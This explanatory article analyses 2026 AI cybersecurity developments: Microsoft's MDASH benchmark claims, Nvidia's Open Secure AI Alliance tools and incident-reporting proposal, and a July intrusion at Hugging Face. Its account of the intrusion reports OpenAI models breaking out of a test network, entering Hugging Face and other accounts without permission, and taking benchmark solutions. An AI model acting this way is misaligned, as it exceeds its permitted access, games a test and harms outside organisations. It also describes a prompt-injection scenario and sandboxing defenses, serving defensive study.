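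These tests are reasonable, but the model card gives few results. Microsoft doesn't report how many jailbreak attempts worked, name the outside company, or say whether that company found problems below critical severity. Limiting access to approved customers is probably a stronger protection than the training, because it works even if someone finds a jailbreak.

Microsoft deliberately made the model cautious at first, so it may refuse an ambiguous request from a legitimate defender. MDASH would then have to give the task to another model, which costs more, or go without the answer, which may leave a flaw undiscovered.

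### What routing saves

Routing means choosing a model for each task. MDASH gives most tasks to the small model and the hardest ones to a large model, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at launch. Let p be the share of tasks that go to the small model, s the small model's cost per task, and l the large model's cost per task. The average cost of a task is:

C = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Suppose the small model costs $0.20 per task and the large one $2. If 90% of tasks go to the small model, the average cost is 0.9 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $2 = $0.38, which is 81% less than using the large model for everything. If only 80% go to the small model, the average rises by 47% to $0.56, because the few tasks that go to the large model account for most of the cost.

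Microsoft claims a saving of 50%, which Suleyman and Gallot measured against Microsoft's own best MDASH setup at the time, a combination of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. The product page advertises "50% of the cost of leading models", which sounds like a comparison with rivals such as Mythos. The old MDASH setup probably used routing already. In the invented example, if that setup sent 80% of tasks to a cheaper model at $0.45 each and the rest to the large model at $2, its average cost would be $0.76, twice the new $0.38. The announcement and the model card give no costs in dollars, so customers can't check the claim or compare it with another company's price.

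The two documents also describe the small model's share of the work differently. According to the announcement, the model handles "up to 90%" of tasks, while according to the card, Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with it. Both can be true, because some models handle many more tasks than others. But 90% is a maximum, and a customer whose code is unusually hard, or whose requests the small model often refuses, will have a lower p and save less.

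Routing can also hide mistakes. If the small model fails to write a working proof of concept, MDASH can detect that nothing crashed and try the large model. But if the small model overlooks a flaw while reading a file, there is no such signal, and the large model may never check that file. Using the small model to save money on scans therefore makes sense only if it finds about as many flaws as the large model would.

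The security company TrendAI built a rival system that tries conventional methods such as fuzzing before turning to a language model. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reports that about 30% of the system's proofs needed no language model, and that trying cheaper methods first can cut costs by more than half.

### How CyberGym works

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built the *CyberGym* benchmark from 1,507 flaws in 188 open source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found the flaws by fuzzing, and the projects' developers had fixed them. For each flaw, the benchmark includes the versions of the program just before and just after the fix, and an input that triggers the flaw.

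CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, which differ in how much the agent is told:

- At Level 0, the agent gets only the unpatched source code and can look for any flaw.
- At Level 1, it also gets a short description of one flaw.
- At Level 2, it also gets a record of where the program crashed when someone triggered that flaw.
- At Level 3, it also gets the patch and the patched code.

Almost all published scores, including Microsoft's, are for Level 1. In one description, a module "does not properly check the length of uncompressed data", which can let the program write past the end of a block of memory. The agent has to find the relevant code and make an input that triggers the mistake. It can test and revise inputs on the unpatched program, but not on the patched one.

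The grader then runs the input on both versions. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. Under the original rule, an input succeeds if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. If both versions crash, the input has probably triggered a different flaw from the one the patch fixed.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their own tests, GPT-5 scored highest, at 22.0%. The description gives a Level 1 agent a head start that a company scanning its own code doesn't have. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so a high score is little evidence that a system can find other kinds of flaw.

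### Three scores for the same system

In the August revision, Suleyman and Gallot explained that their 96% score counted any crash, and added two lower scores. The task counts in the table follow from the percentages.

| Measure | What counts as a success | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Tasks out of 1,507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the unpatched program, whichever flaw is responsible | 95.95% | about 1,446 |
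| Target flaw, any attempt | At least one of the inputs triggers the described flaw | 90.4% | about 1,362 |
| Final submission | The single input that the system chooses triggers the described flaw | 86.3% | about 1,300 |

Suppose the description is of a flaw in how an image library reads color tables. MDASH makes one file that crashes the part of the library that reads image sizes, and another that triggers the color-table flaw. The first file is enough to pass the any-crash measure, and the second is enough to pass the target measure. If MDASH then submits the first file as its final answer, it fails the strictest measure even though it also made the right file.

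In about 84 tasks, MDASH crashed the program but never triggered the described flaw. In about 62 others, it found an input that triggered the right flaw but got no credit for its final answer. Choosing which input to submit is hard because MDASH can't test its inputs on the patched program and has to work out from the code and the crash report which flaw it has triggered. Microsoft also removed some borderline crashes from its final-submission score, which may account for part of the difference.

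The any-crash measure has some value. When agents in the original study missed their targets, some of the crashes they caused led the researchers to 10 previously unknown flaws and 17 incomplete patches. A company scanning its own software would want to know about any real flaw. The any-crash score is misleading mainly when compared with a score that counts only the described flaw.

### Whether the lead over Mythos holds

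Microsoft made that comparison in its launch chart, which put MDASH's 95.95% next to four rival results between 83.2% and 85.6%. The rival results were almost certainly scores for the described flaw.

In May, the CyberGym leaderboard ranked systems by how many target flaws they reproduced. A page about Anthropic's results, titled *CyberGym*, gives Mythos Preview a score of 0.83 for "targeted vulnerability reproduction", with one attempt per task. TrendAI's August copy of the leaderboard lists the later Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. The 95.95% score is 12.15 points above Mythos 5's, so the 12-point claim probably refers to that model.

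On the target measure, MDASH's lead over Mythos 5 shrinks to 6.6 points if any of its inputs may count, and to 2.5 points, or about 38 tasks, if only the final one does. The fairer comparison depends on whether Anthropic's model also had to choose a single final input. CyberGym introduced that rule in July, and older scores may not follow it. Microsoft was right that MDASH beat all four rivals in the chart, but wrong about the margin. Even MDASH's lowest score was ahead of all four, though its narrowest lead was only 0.7 points.

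The comparison also sets a harness against single models. MDASH combines several models, while the Mythos and GPT entries each use one, usually with much simpler software around it. For a customer choosing between finished products, other harnesses are a better comparison, and MDASH looks less impressive against them. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS topped the leaderboard with 95.02%, submitting a single final input per task. MDASH scored 86.3% on the same kind of measure.

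TrendAI's copy of the leaderboard lists MDASH at 91.0%, which matches none of Microsoft's three figures. That score may be for another version of MDASH or for an entry scored under the older rule.

Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing the two lower scores, but it added them to the bottom of the page more than two weeks after the launch and left the original chart in place. By then, The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* had already repeated the 12-point lead.

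### What the new model added to MDASH

Microsoft writes in the model card that replacing 80% of MDASH's models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash improved the CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%.

This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier results. In June, before the new model came out, Microsoft reported that MDASH had reached 96.55% on the any-crash measure. Microsoft had kept the same models from its previous CyberGym test so that any gain would come from the software around them. The 88.4% in the card is probably the score from that previous test, before Microsoft rebuilt MDASH.

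According to the June post, MDASH became better at identifying which code to examine, tracing how functions call each other, skipping agents irrelevant to a task, and finding where untrusted data enters a program. Those entry points include fuzz harnesses, the small programs developers write to feed test inputs into their software. Finding these harnesses probably helps more on CyberGym than elsewhere, because all the software flaws in CyberGym come from a fuzzing service, and many companies' programs have no fuzz harnesses.

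MDASH scored slightly lower with the new model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, than it did in June, failing about 61 of 1,507 tasks instead of 52. The difference could easily be chance, and Microsoft may have changed other parts of MDASH in between. The small model probably left the score about the same while halving the cost. That is a useful achievement, and it fits the "comparable performance" Microsoft promises on the product page better than the improvement it claims in the card.

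Microsoft could probably also have built a stronger version for launch. In June, it projected a score of 98.1% with newer OpenAI models, assuming they would still solve every task the old ones had solved.

It is unclear how much of the benchmark work the small model does. The card lists discovery, validation, triage and patching among the model's jobs, but not writing proofs of concept, even though Microsoft trained it on that too. Every CyberGym task ends with a proof of concept, and in June MDASH failed most often at proving. If GPT-5.4 writes most of the difficult proofs, much of the 96% depends on a model that Microsoft didn't make. Microsoft could settle this by running the same version of MDASH with and without the small model and publishing all three scores for both.

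### How the model does by itself

Microsoft also tested the model without MDASH, using only simple software that let it run commands. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications. On CyberSecEval 4, it scored 0.553 for reasoning about threat intelligence and 0.33 for analyzing malware. These modest results give customers little reason to expect the model to be good at investigating break-ins, which Microsoft plans to use it for in Perception.

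The model scored 0.651 on CRSBench, a test for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. OpenSSF, an open source security group, reports that three general coding agents patched between 86.3% and 87.3% of CRSBench's flaws. These results can't be reliably compared with the model's score, because the card doesn't explain how the score was calculated, and the note beside it suggests that it covers proofs of vulnerability as well as patches.

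Microsoft's model scored zero in all three ExploitGym categories, which are operating system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers. According to *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, the agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. Anthropic says the test has 898 patched flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them and GPT-5.5 on 120.

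Microsoft would want a zero from a model meant only for defense. However, it is unclear from the card whether the model tried and failed or refused to try. This matters because a jailbreak may get around a refusal but can't supply an ability that the model lacks. The CVEBench score suggests that the model doesn't refuse all exploit work, since it succeeded at some. The zero also makes the model less useful to defenders. MDASH's developers want to generate full exploits to judge how serious a flaw is, and they will need a different model for that.

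### Why Level 1 no longer separates the best systems

CyberGym scores rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 83.1% for Mythos in April 2026, and several companies have since passed 90%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer rank the best systems.

A benchmark can be saturated well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. depthfirst found failures that came from the test software, or from descriptions that didn't match the patch. It concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. In their own manual review of 300 descriptions, Wang and colleagues found that 96% were good enough. If that rate holds across the benchmark, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks have a poor description, almost as many as MDASH failed in July.

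depthfirst sells a competing product and has its own tests to promote, but the argument is sound. Microsoft used CyberGym to decide which parts of MDASH to improve, then reported its score on the same 1,507 tasks. TrendAI went through 60 rounds of development on the way to its 97%, and its system stores inputs that worked on related flaws for later use. This is a sensible way to build a product. But a student who has practiced on the exam questions will usually do better on them than on new ones, and CyberGym has no hidden set of questions.

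Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The software flaws used in CyberGym became public between 2017 and April 2025, and the fixes are in the projects' public histories. Microsoft trained its model on public code from GitHub, including records of past changes. The company removed material that overlapped with evaluation benchmarks, but its data summary doesn't list the benchmarks, and removing test questions doesn't necessarily remove the original fixes.

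The available evidence suggests this is a smaller problem than tuning. Shi and colleagues compared models' success rates on flaws from before and after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. They did not test Microsoft's model.

### Tests of finding and fixing new flaws

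CyberGym-E2E, by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to what a company needs. It covers 920 software flaws, and the agent gets the code and the tools to build it but no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and patch it without breaking the project's own tests. In a separate, easier test, the agent receives a triggering input and a crash report and only has to write the patch.

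The table shows results for models from early 2026, most of them with limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task.

| Model | Patches a flaw it is shown | Finds and patches any flaw | Finds and patches the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the $10 limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

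GPT-5.4, which was also MDASH's large model in July, fixed some flaw in about two thirds of the tasks but the recorded one in fewer than a quarter. Nobody had told the agents which flaw to look for, so fixing a different one was not a mistake. The gap of almost 44 points shows how much the description helps at Level 1, where MDASH's any-crash and target scores are less than six points apart. The gap also matters to defenders, because an agent that fixes one flaw and stops may leave the one an attacker will use. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) suggests telling agents to continue searching after their first success.

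Removing the $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%. This supports Microsoft's case for a cheap model, since a company with a fixed budget could search for longer. But Microsoft's launch documents don't include a CyberGym-E2E score for MDASH, so outsiders can't tell whether the small model searches well enough to benefit from the extra time.

The patching scores are probably too high. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the successful patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying mistake in place. Some agents also reported success without checking their patches. Like CyberGym, the benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++.

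Vals AI's newer *CyberBench* (2026) covers more recent models and uses flaws from after CyberGym's period, so models are less likely to have seen the fixes. In 60 tasks, the agent has to find and trigger a flaw without a description of it, and in another 56 it has to patch a flaw that it is shown. On 5 November, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. With only 116 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too large to rank these three models reliably.

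Wonder cost $3.66 per test, while GPT-6 Luna scored 76.25% for $0.13 and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% for $0.05. Cheap general models can now come close to the best expensive ones on this kind of work. This is good evidence for routing tasks among models, but it weakens the case for paying for a specialized small model like Microsoft's, which isn't on the list.

Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which probably explains some very low scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, and its tests lasted about four minutes on average, much less time than most other models' tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% in its ordinary version and 74.58% in a version labeled "CVP", which is probably for approved security users. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, and an approved defender might get much better results from the model.

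CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and CyberBench don't measure the number of false alarms per confirmed flaw, which depthfirst wants future tests to include. A company considering MDASH could measure this by scanning a version of its own software from a year ago. The company knows which flaws its developers have fixed since then, so it can count how many of them MDASH finds, how many hours its staff spend on false alarms, and what the scan costs. Running a cheap general model on the same code would show whether Microsoft's system is worth the extra money.

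## The tools and incident sharing of Nvidia's alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance mostly offers free tools that companies can run, inspect and change themselves, whereas Microsoft sells its security agents. The alliance has also proposed a scheme for companies to tell each other about accidents with AI agents.

### Members and governance

Nvidia launched the alliance with 36 other organizations, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists them all. By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members. Nvidia has since added the newcomers to its launch page and calls all of them "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which joined eight days after the launch.

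A long list of members is weak evidence of how much they work together. Futurum Group analysts Patience, Montenegro and Ashley (2026) warned buyers in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* not to treat the number of endorsements as proof that open models are safer.

Nvidia said the alliance would build on two efforts of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects. One is OpenSSF, which develops security tools and good practices. The other is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June to coordinate repairs. When several companies find the same flaw in an open source program, the volunteers who maintain it may get duplicate reports and conflicting patches. Akrites gives them a single response team to work with, and takes over critical packages that nobody maintains. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security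 company Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open source flaws found in recent months had patches.

The founders of Akrites include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but none of them joined Nvidia's alliance at its launch. Muncaster (2026) noted such absences the next day in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members on 2 September, according to The Stack.

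The alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation that day, and the foundation followed with a press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Neither Nvidia's launch page nor the alliance's home page includes a charter, a budget or decision-making rules. Linux Foundation projects normally adopt a charter, so the alliance may well have one. But a company thinking of joining can't tell from either page who chooses the alliance's projects, or how many members it would take to outvote Nvidia. Akrites's funding was clearer from the start. It gets seed funding from another Linux Foundation fund, and members such as Ericsson contribute money and staff.

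### How NOOA runs an agent

Nvidia released one new tool with the alliance, a research harness called NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agents). It is meant to make agents as easy to test and trace as ordinary software. Developers often have to spread an agent's instructions, tools and control logic over several files and formats. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) explains that NOOA lets them write the whole agent as a single piece of Python code.

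Some of the agent's functions contain normal code. Others have only a name, a description and the type of result they must return, with three dots in place of code. When the program reaches the dots, NOOA uses a language model to carry out the function.

Suppose a company builds an agent to look for stolen accounts in a table of two million sign-ins. A normal function checks whether an internet address belongs to the company. The model's function has to return a verdict and a list of the sign-ins that support it. One round of work goes like this:

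1. NOOA assembles what the model will read, which includes its instructions, the history so far and the current state of the agent. The table appears only as a name, a length and a few sample rows, because two million rows would not fit.
2. The model writes a few lines of Python. They might pick out every account that signed in from two countries within an hour, then run the address check on each.
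3. NOOA rejects the code if it contains certain dangerous commands. Otherwise it runs the code on the full table.
4. NOOA adds the code, its output and any errors to a log. The model reads the output and either writes more code or returns a verdict.
5. NOOA checks that the verdict has the required form. If the list of sign-ins is missing, the model gets an error message and has to continue.

An analyst can read the log to see which sign-ins the agent examined and how. A developer can test the address check without running a model, which makes it easier to tell whether the code or the model caused a wrong verdict.

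The last step helps with agents that stop too early. Furgale and colleagues compared NOOA with OpenCode, a harness that ends a run as soon as the model replies without using a tool. On a benchmark of command-line jobs, 77% of OpenCode's failed runs with GPT-5.5 ended within ten steps. NOOA's agent could finish only by naming a cause, its evidence and a command to verify the result. It completed 73.0% of the jobs, against 60.7% for OpenCode at the same reasoning setting. NOOA could likewise require a triage agent to attach log records before closing an alert, but it would check only the form of the answer, not whether the records support the verdict.

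On CyberGym, NOOA solved 86.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's Codex solved 64.9% with the same model. Neither had internet access. Codex reached 83.5% once it had internet access and instructions on how to submit answers in the benchmark's format, so much of NOOA's lead may come from handling submissions properly rather than from understanding code better.

Small models are less reliable in NOOA than large ones. Ten models, all from mid-2026 or earlier, together passed 97.9% of 4,400 test runs. On the six hardest kinds of test, such as keeping track of many items or recovering from errors, the large models passed 93.9% of runs and the small ones 70.8%. This matters for the alliance's aims because most companies could afford to run only small models on their own computers.

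### What OpenShell adds

NOOA runs the model's code with whatever access the agent's own program has. According to Furgale and colleagues, its check for dangerous commands keeps the agent running properly but doesn't protect the computer. A hijacked agent might be able to alter NOOA's log, so a company should keep a copy where the agent can't write. Furgale and colleagues recommend running NOOA inside OpenShell, Nvidia's open source software, which Nvidia says isolates each agent in a sandbox that controls what the agent can reach.

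An attacker could hide an instruction in one of the two million sign-in records, telling the agent to send the whole table to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction and writes code that opens a connection, NOOA may well run the code, because many legitimate programs open connections.

The request then goes through controls outside the agent. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, gives the general sequence. The harness requests an action, and a policy layer checks the agent's identity and applies any rules, budgets and approvals. An enforcement layer then allows, narrows or blocks the action. If the company lets this agent connect only to its log server, any other connection fails and the table stays where it is, however the attacker worded the instruction.

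Furgale and colleagues used a similar arrangement, though they don't call it OpenShell, when NOOA agents played puzzle games. The operating system blocked the agents' code from the network and from all files except those on a list, and limited its memory and running time. An audit of 13,335 logs found no leaks and one attempted escape, which NOOA's own check stopped. That is encouraging, but puzzle games are a less demanding test than a company network that an intruder has entered.

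A sandbox also has to permit the actions the agent's job requires. If the agent is allowed to disable accounts, a planted instruction could lead it to disable the wrong one, and the sandbox would not prevent this. Serious actions therefore still need human approval.

### Checking skills and models before use

Agents increasingly load skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of job, such as investigating a suspicious email. A criminal who alters a popular skill could hijack every agent that uses it. Nvidia scans the skills it publishes for prompt injection and tampered tools, and describes each one on a card. It also signs each skill cryptographically, using a secret key to compute a code from the skill's file. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

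After an accident, investigators can use the signature to check whether someone had tampered with the skill. The signature doesn't guarantee that the skill was safe to begin with, since the publisher may have signed a harmful instruction that the scan missed. Signing also doesn't help with instructions planted in emails and log records, which nobody signs.

Garak, another Nvidia tool, tests the model itself. Security teams use it before release to try known attacks and see whether the model leaks data, follows planted instructions or drops its safeguards. Garak can find only the weaknesses it has tests for. A model that passes may also behave differently once it has tools and a company's data, so teams need to test the finished agent too. Microsoft's RAMPART is better suited to that, because it turns past incidents and red-team findings into tests that run every time developers change the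 software.

### What other members contributed

Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing permissions. A company might write a rule that lets its investigating agent isolate laptops but never servers. Each time the agent tries to isolate a machine, conventional software checks the request against the rules and allows or denies it. Unlike a language model, this software always makes the same decision on the same request. Software can also analyze the rules in advance, for example to check whether any would let the agent reach the payroll database.

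Uber released the main parts of ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), which records what agents do and links each prompt to the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the results. It runs a lightweight check on sessions, then a more thorough one on those that look most like threats. ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices, so it can run at the scale of a large company. Nvidia's post doesn't include figures for how many threats ADR catches or how many false alarms it raises. If it wrongly flagged one session in 1,000, Uber's staff would get more than 200 false alarms a day.

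Many of these tools are older than the alliance. Cedar and Garak have been open source since 2023. Uber must have built ADR before the alliance launched, since it was already running at that scale eight days afterward. NOOA was new to the public, but Furgale and colleagues were already comparing it with rival harnesses in early July. So far, the alliance has mostly gathered its members' existing work in one place, which helps security teams that would otherwise have to find and compare the tools themselves.

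Some of the contributions overlap, since Microsoft, Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa and Wiz each have their own system for finding software flaws. Not all of them are open. Nvidia lists MDASH among the contributions to an "open defense stack", but Furgale and colleagues, who also work for Nvidia, mark it as closed in their comparison of CyberGym results. A company that wants to inspect or adapt its flaw-finding software will have to choose a system other than MDASH.

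Patience and colleagues pointed out that the alliance addresses security teams, but the engineers who build and release a company's software will decide whether to adopt measures such as identity standards and signed patches. They also noted that none of the launch contributions settled who may give an agent access to live systems during an attack, or who can quickly take that access away. Okta has since begun work on part of this problem, with sample software that lets agents in OpenShell sign in to company applications securely.

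### Reporting accidents through SAFE

The alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led its drafting, according to SiliconANGLE. Companies usually investigate AI accidents privately, so others may repeat the same mistakes.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any AI system that gets into another organization's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Members would also report some near misses. They would have to report honest mistakes too, such as when an agent mistook a real server for a simulated one and broke into it.

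The table combines the deadlines from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate and subject to security limits |
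| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) also lists the versions of the model and its safeguards, records of approvals, and a full timeline. SAFE's reviewers would look for failures that recur across companies and would publish remedies, such as tests, detection rules and recommended settings.

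Suppose a company tells an agent to test its web shop. The agent finds a password in a file, uses it to enter a payment supplier's server, and keeps going. The company tells the supplier and reports the incident to SAFE, which has already received four similar reports. In all five cases, the agent could connect to any address on the internet. SAFE could then recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved targets, a measure the draft already lists as an example. Companies could enforce it with a sandbox such as OpenShell, without needing to know who had the incidents.

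SAFE's first reports are confidential, and the Linux Foundation says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers. However, SAFE doesn't give companies legal protection, known as safe harbor, when they disclose their accidents. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that people suing a company could demand the records it had preserved. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as possible.

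SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise computing business, told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. Flight recorders are separate from NASA's system, which collects voluntary reports, removes the names and gives the people who report some protection from penalties. The recorders are for accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain them. SAFE would ask companies to hand over similar records voluntarily, without the protection that encourages pilots to report.

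Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but a company that reports on its own agent may look negligent rather than like the victim of an attack. SAFE would be more convincing if it removed names from reports before its reviewers saw them and if lawmakers protected the senders.

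SAFE's incident sharing also depends on who joins. An OpenAI model under evaluation caused the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the kind of incident SAFE is meant to cover, but OpenAI would have no duty under SAFE to report another one unless it joined.

In September, the alliance's home page still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance doesn't appear to have adopted final rules or started taking reports by early December.

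### Nvidia's influence

The main criticism of the alliance is that it serves Nvidia. Nvidia's security products page promotes the alliance alongside the security hardware it sells. Patience and colleagues compared NOOA to CUDA, the software that made Nvidia's chips the usual choice for AI. They argued that giving NOOA away gives Nvidia influence over how the whole industry tests and audits agents. Other members are already building on Nvidia's tools. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on OpenShell, Okta's sample software is for agents inside OpenShell, and CrowdStrike trained its triage model from Nvidia's Nemotron.

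Part of this concern has good answers. Patience and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's stake doesn't make its security argument wrong, and the other members have their own reasons to take part. Many of them build products on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so good open models would give them more power to negotiate prices. NOOA also works with other companies' models, and Furgale and colleagues tested it with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Because its code is open, a company could keep using and changing it if Nvidia lost interest.

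The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in response to concern about Nvidia's control. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move and called it "a little troubling" for one company to largely direct such a group. Competitors should now be more willing to contribute code, because Nvidia no longer runs the group that receives it. The Linux Foundation has long hosted projects for competing companies.

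Even with a neutral host, Nvidia's engineers will probably shape the results if they do most of the work. Published voting rules and a list of who works on each project would help keep decisions neutral.

The alliance is also not yet much of a standards body, which would have a procedure for agreeing on specifications that different companies' products can follow. Its home page lists one draft, about reporting incidents. Patience and colleagues questioned whether the alliance would agree on shared technical standards or remain a loose collection of members' own products. A common format for agent logs would be a good place to start. SAFE's reviewers would need one to compare accidents at different companies, and with one, a security team could use ADR to examine an agent built with NOOA without writing software to connect them.

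## Whether defenders need open models

Hugging Face, a founding member of Nvidia's alliance, disclosed a break-in eleven days before the alliance launched. The incident strengthened the case for open models because commercial AI services had blocked part of the company's investigation, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, so it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that normally block high-risk requests.

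The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made the company's data-processing software run the intruder's code. The intruder collected credentials and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, its models took test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database.

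Hugging Face already used language models to triage its security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. They also had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to reconstruct the order of events and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models from commercial providers for the analysis, which required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

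When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity from its side, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services during the incident.

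### What one investigation can prove

Safeguards can clearly block a defender during an attack. How well GLM-5.2 did the analysis is less certain, because Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate and no comparison with another model's analysis.

This investigation may also have been easier than most, because Hugging Face could reconstruct the actions from logs that the agent itself had left on a code sandbox. Most victims have only what their sensors happened to record.

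Hugging Face also has engineers who work with large models every day, and it makes money from hosting open ones. A retailer with three security staff would find this much harder. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a far smaller model would be enough for companies without expensive servers. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2. A company could test this cheaply on an old incident before buying anything.

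The intrusion provides little evidence about whether open models help attackers. The models involved were closed, and their developer had turned the safeguards down, although Hugging Face initially guessed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent this accident, but it let OpenAI shut the prototype down afterwards, which nobody could do with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

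Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

A closed provider can also check customers' identities and let verified customers do security work it would refuse to others. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, which defenders can apply to join. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find and fix software flaws.

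Vetted access would probably have solved the refusal problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. The providers blocked the requests because they couldn't tell who was asking, and vetting would have established that. Vals AI's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that approved users meet fewer refusals. OpenAI gave Hugging Face Trusted Access only after the intrusion. A company that applies during a weekend intrusion may not get an answer in time.

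Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send the logs, which referred to stolen credentials, to a closed model's provider for the model to process them. If it had used OpenAI's service, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in. Investigators normally avoid giving evidence to someone involved in the case, although OpenAI cooperated with the investigation and nothing suggests it would have misused the data.

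Trusted Access suits incident response better than Glasswing, because a company can apply for access and use it in its own emergencies. Glasswing suits software that many others depend on. A small business that will never get access to Mythos still benefits if the maker of its operating system uses Mythos to fix a flaw.

Both programs let the provider monitor what customers do and end their access, which helps if a criminal steals an approved account. But the provider could also suspend a defender's account by mistake during an attack. It is therefore sensible for defenders to have vetted access to a strong closed model for most work and a tested open model for sensitive evidence and emergencies.

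### The case for open models

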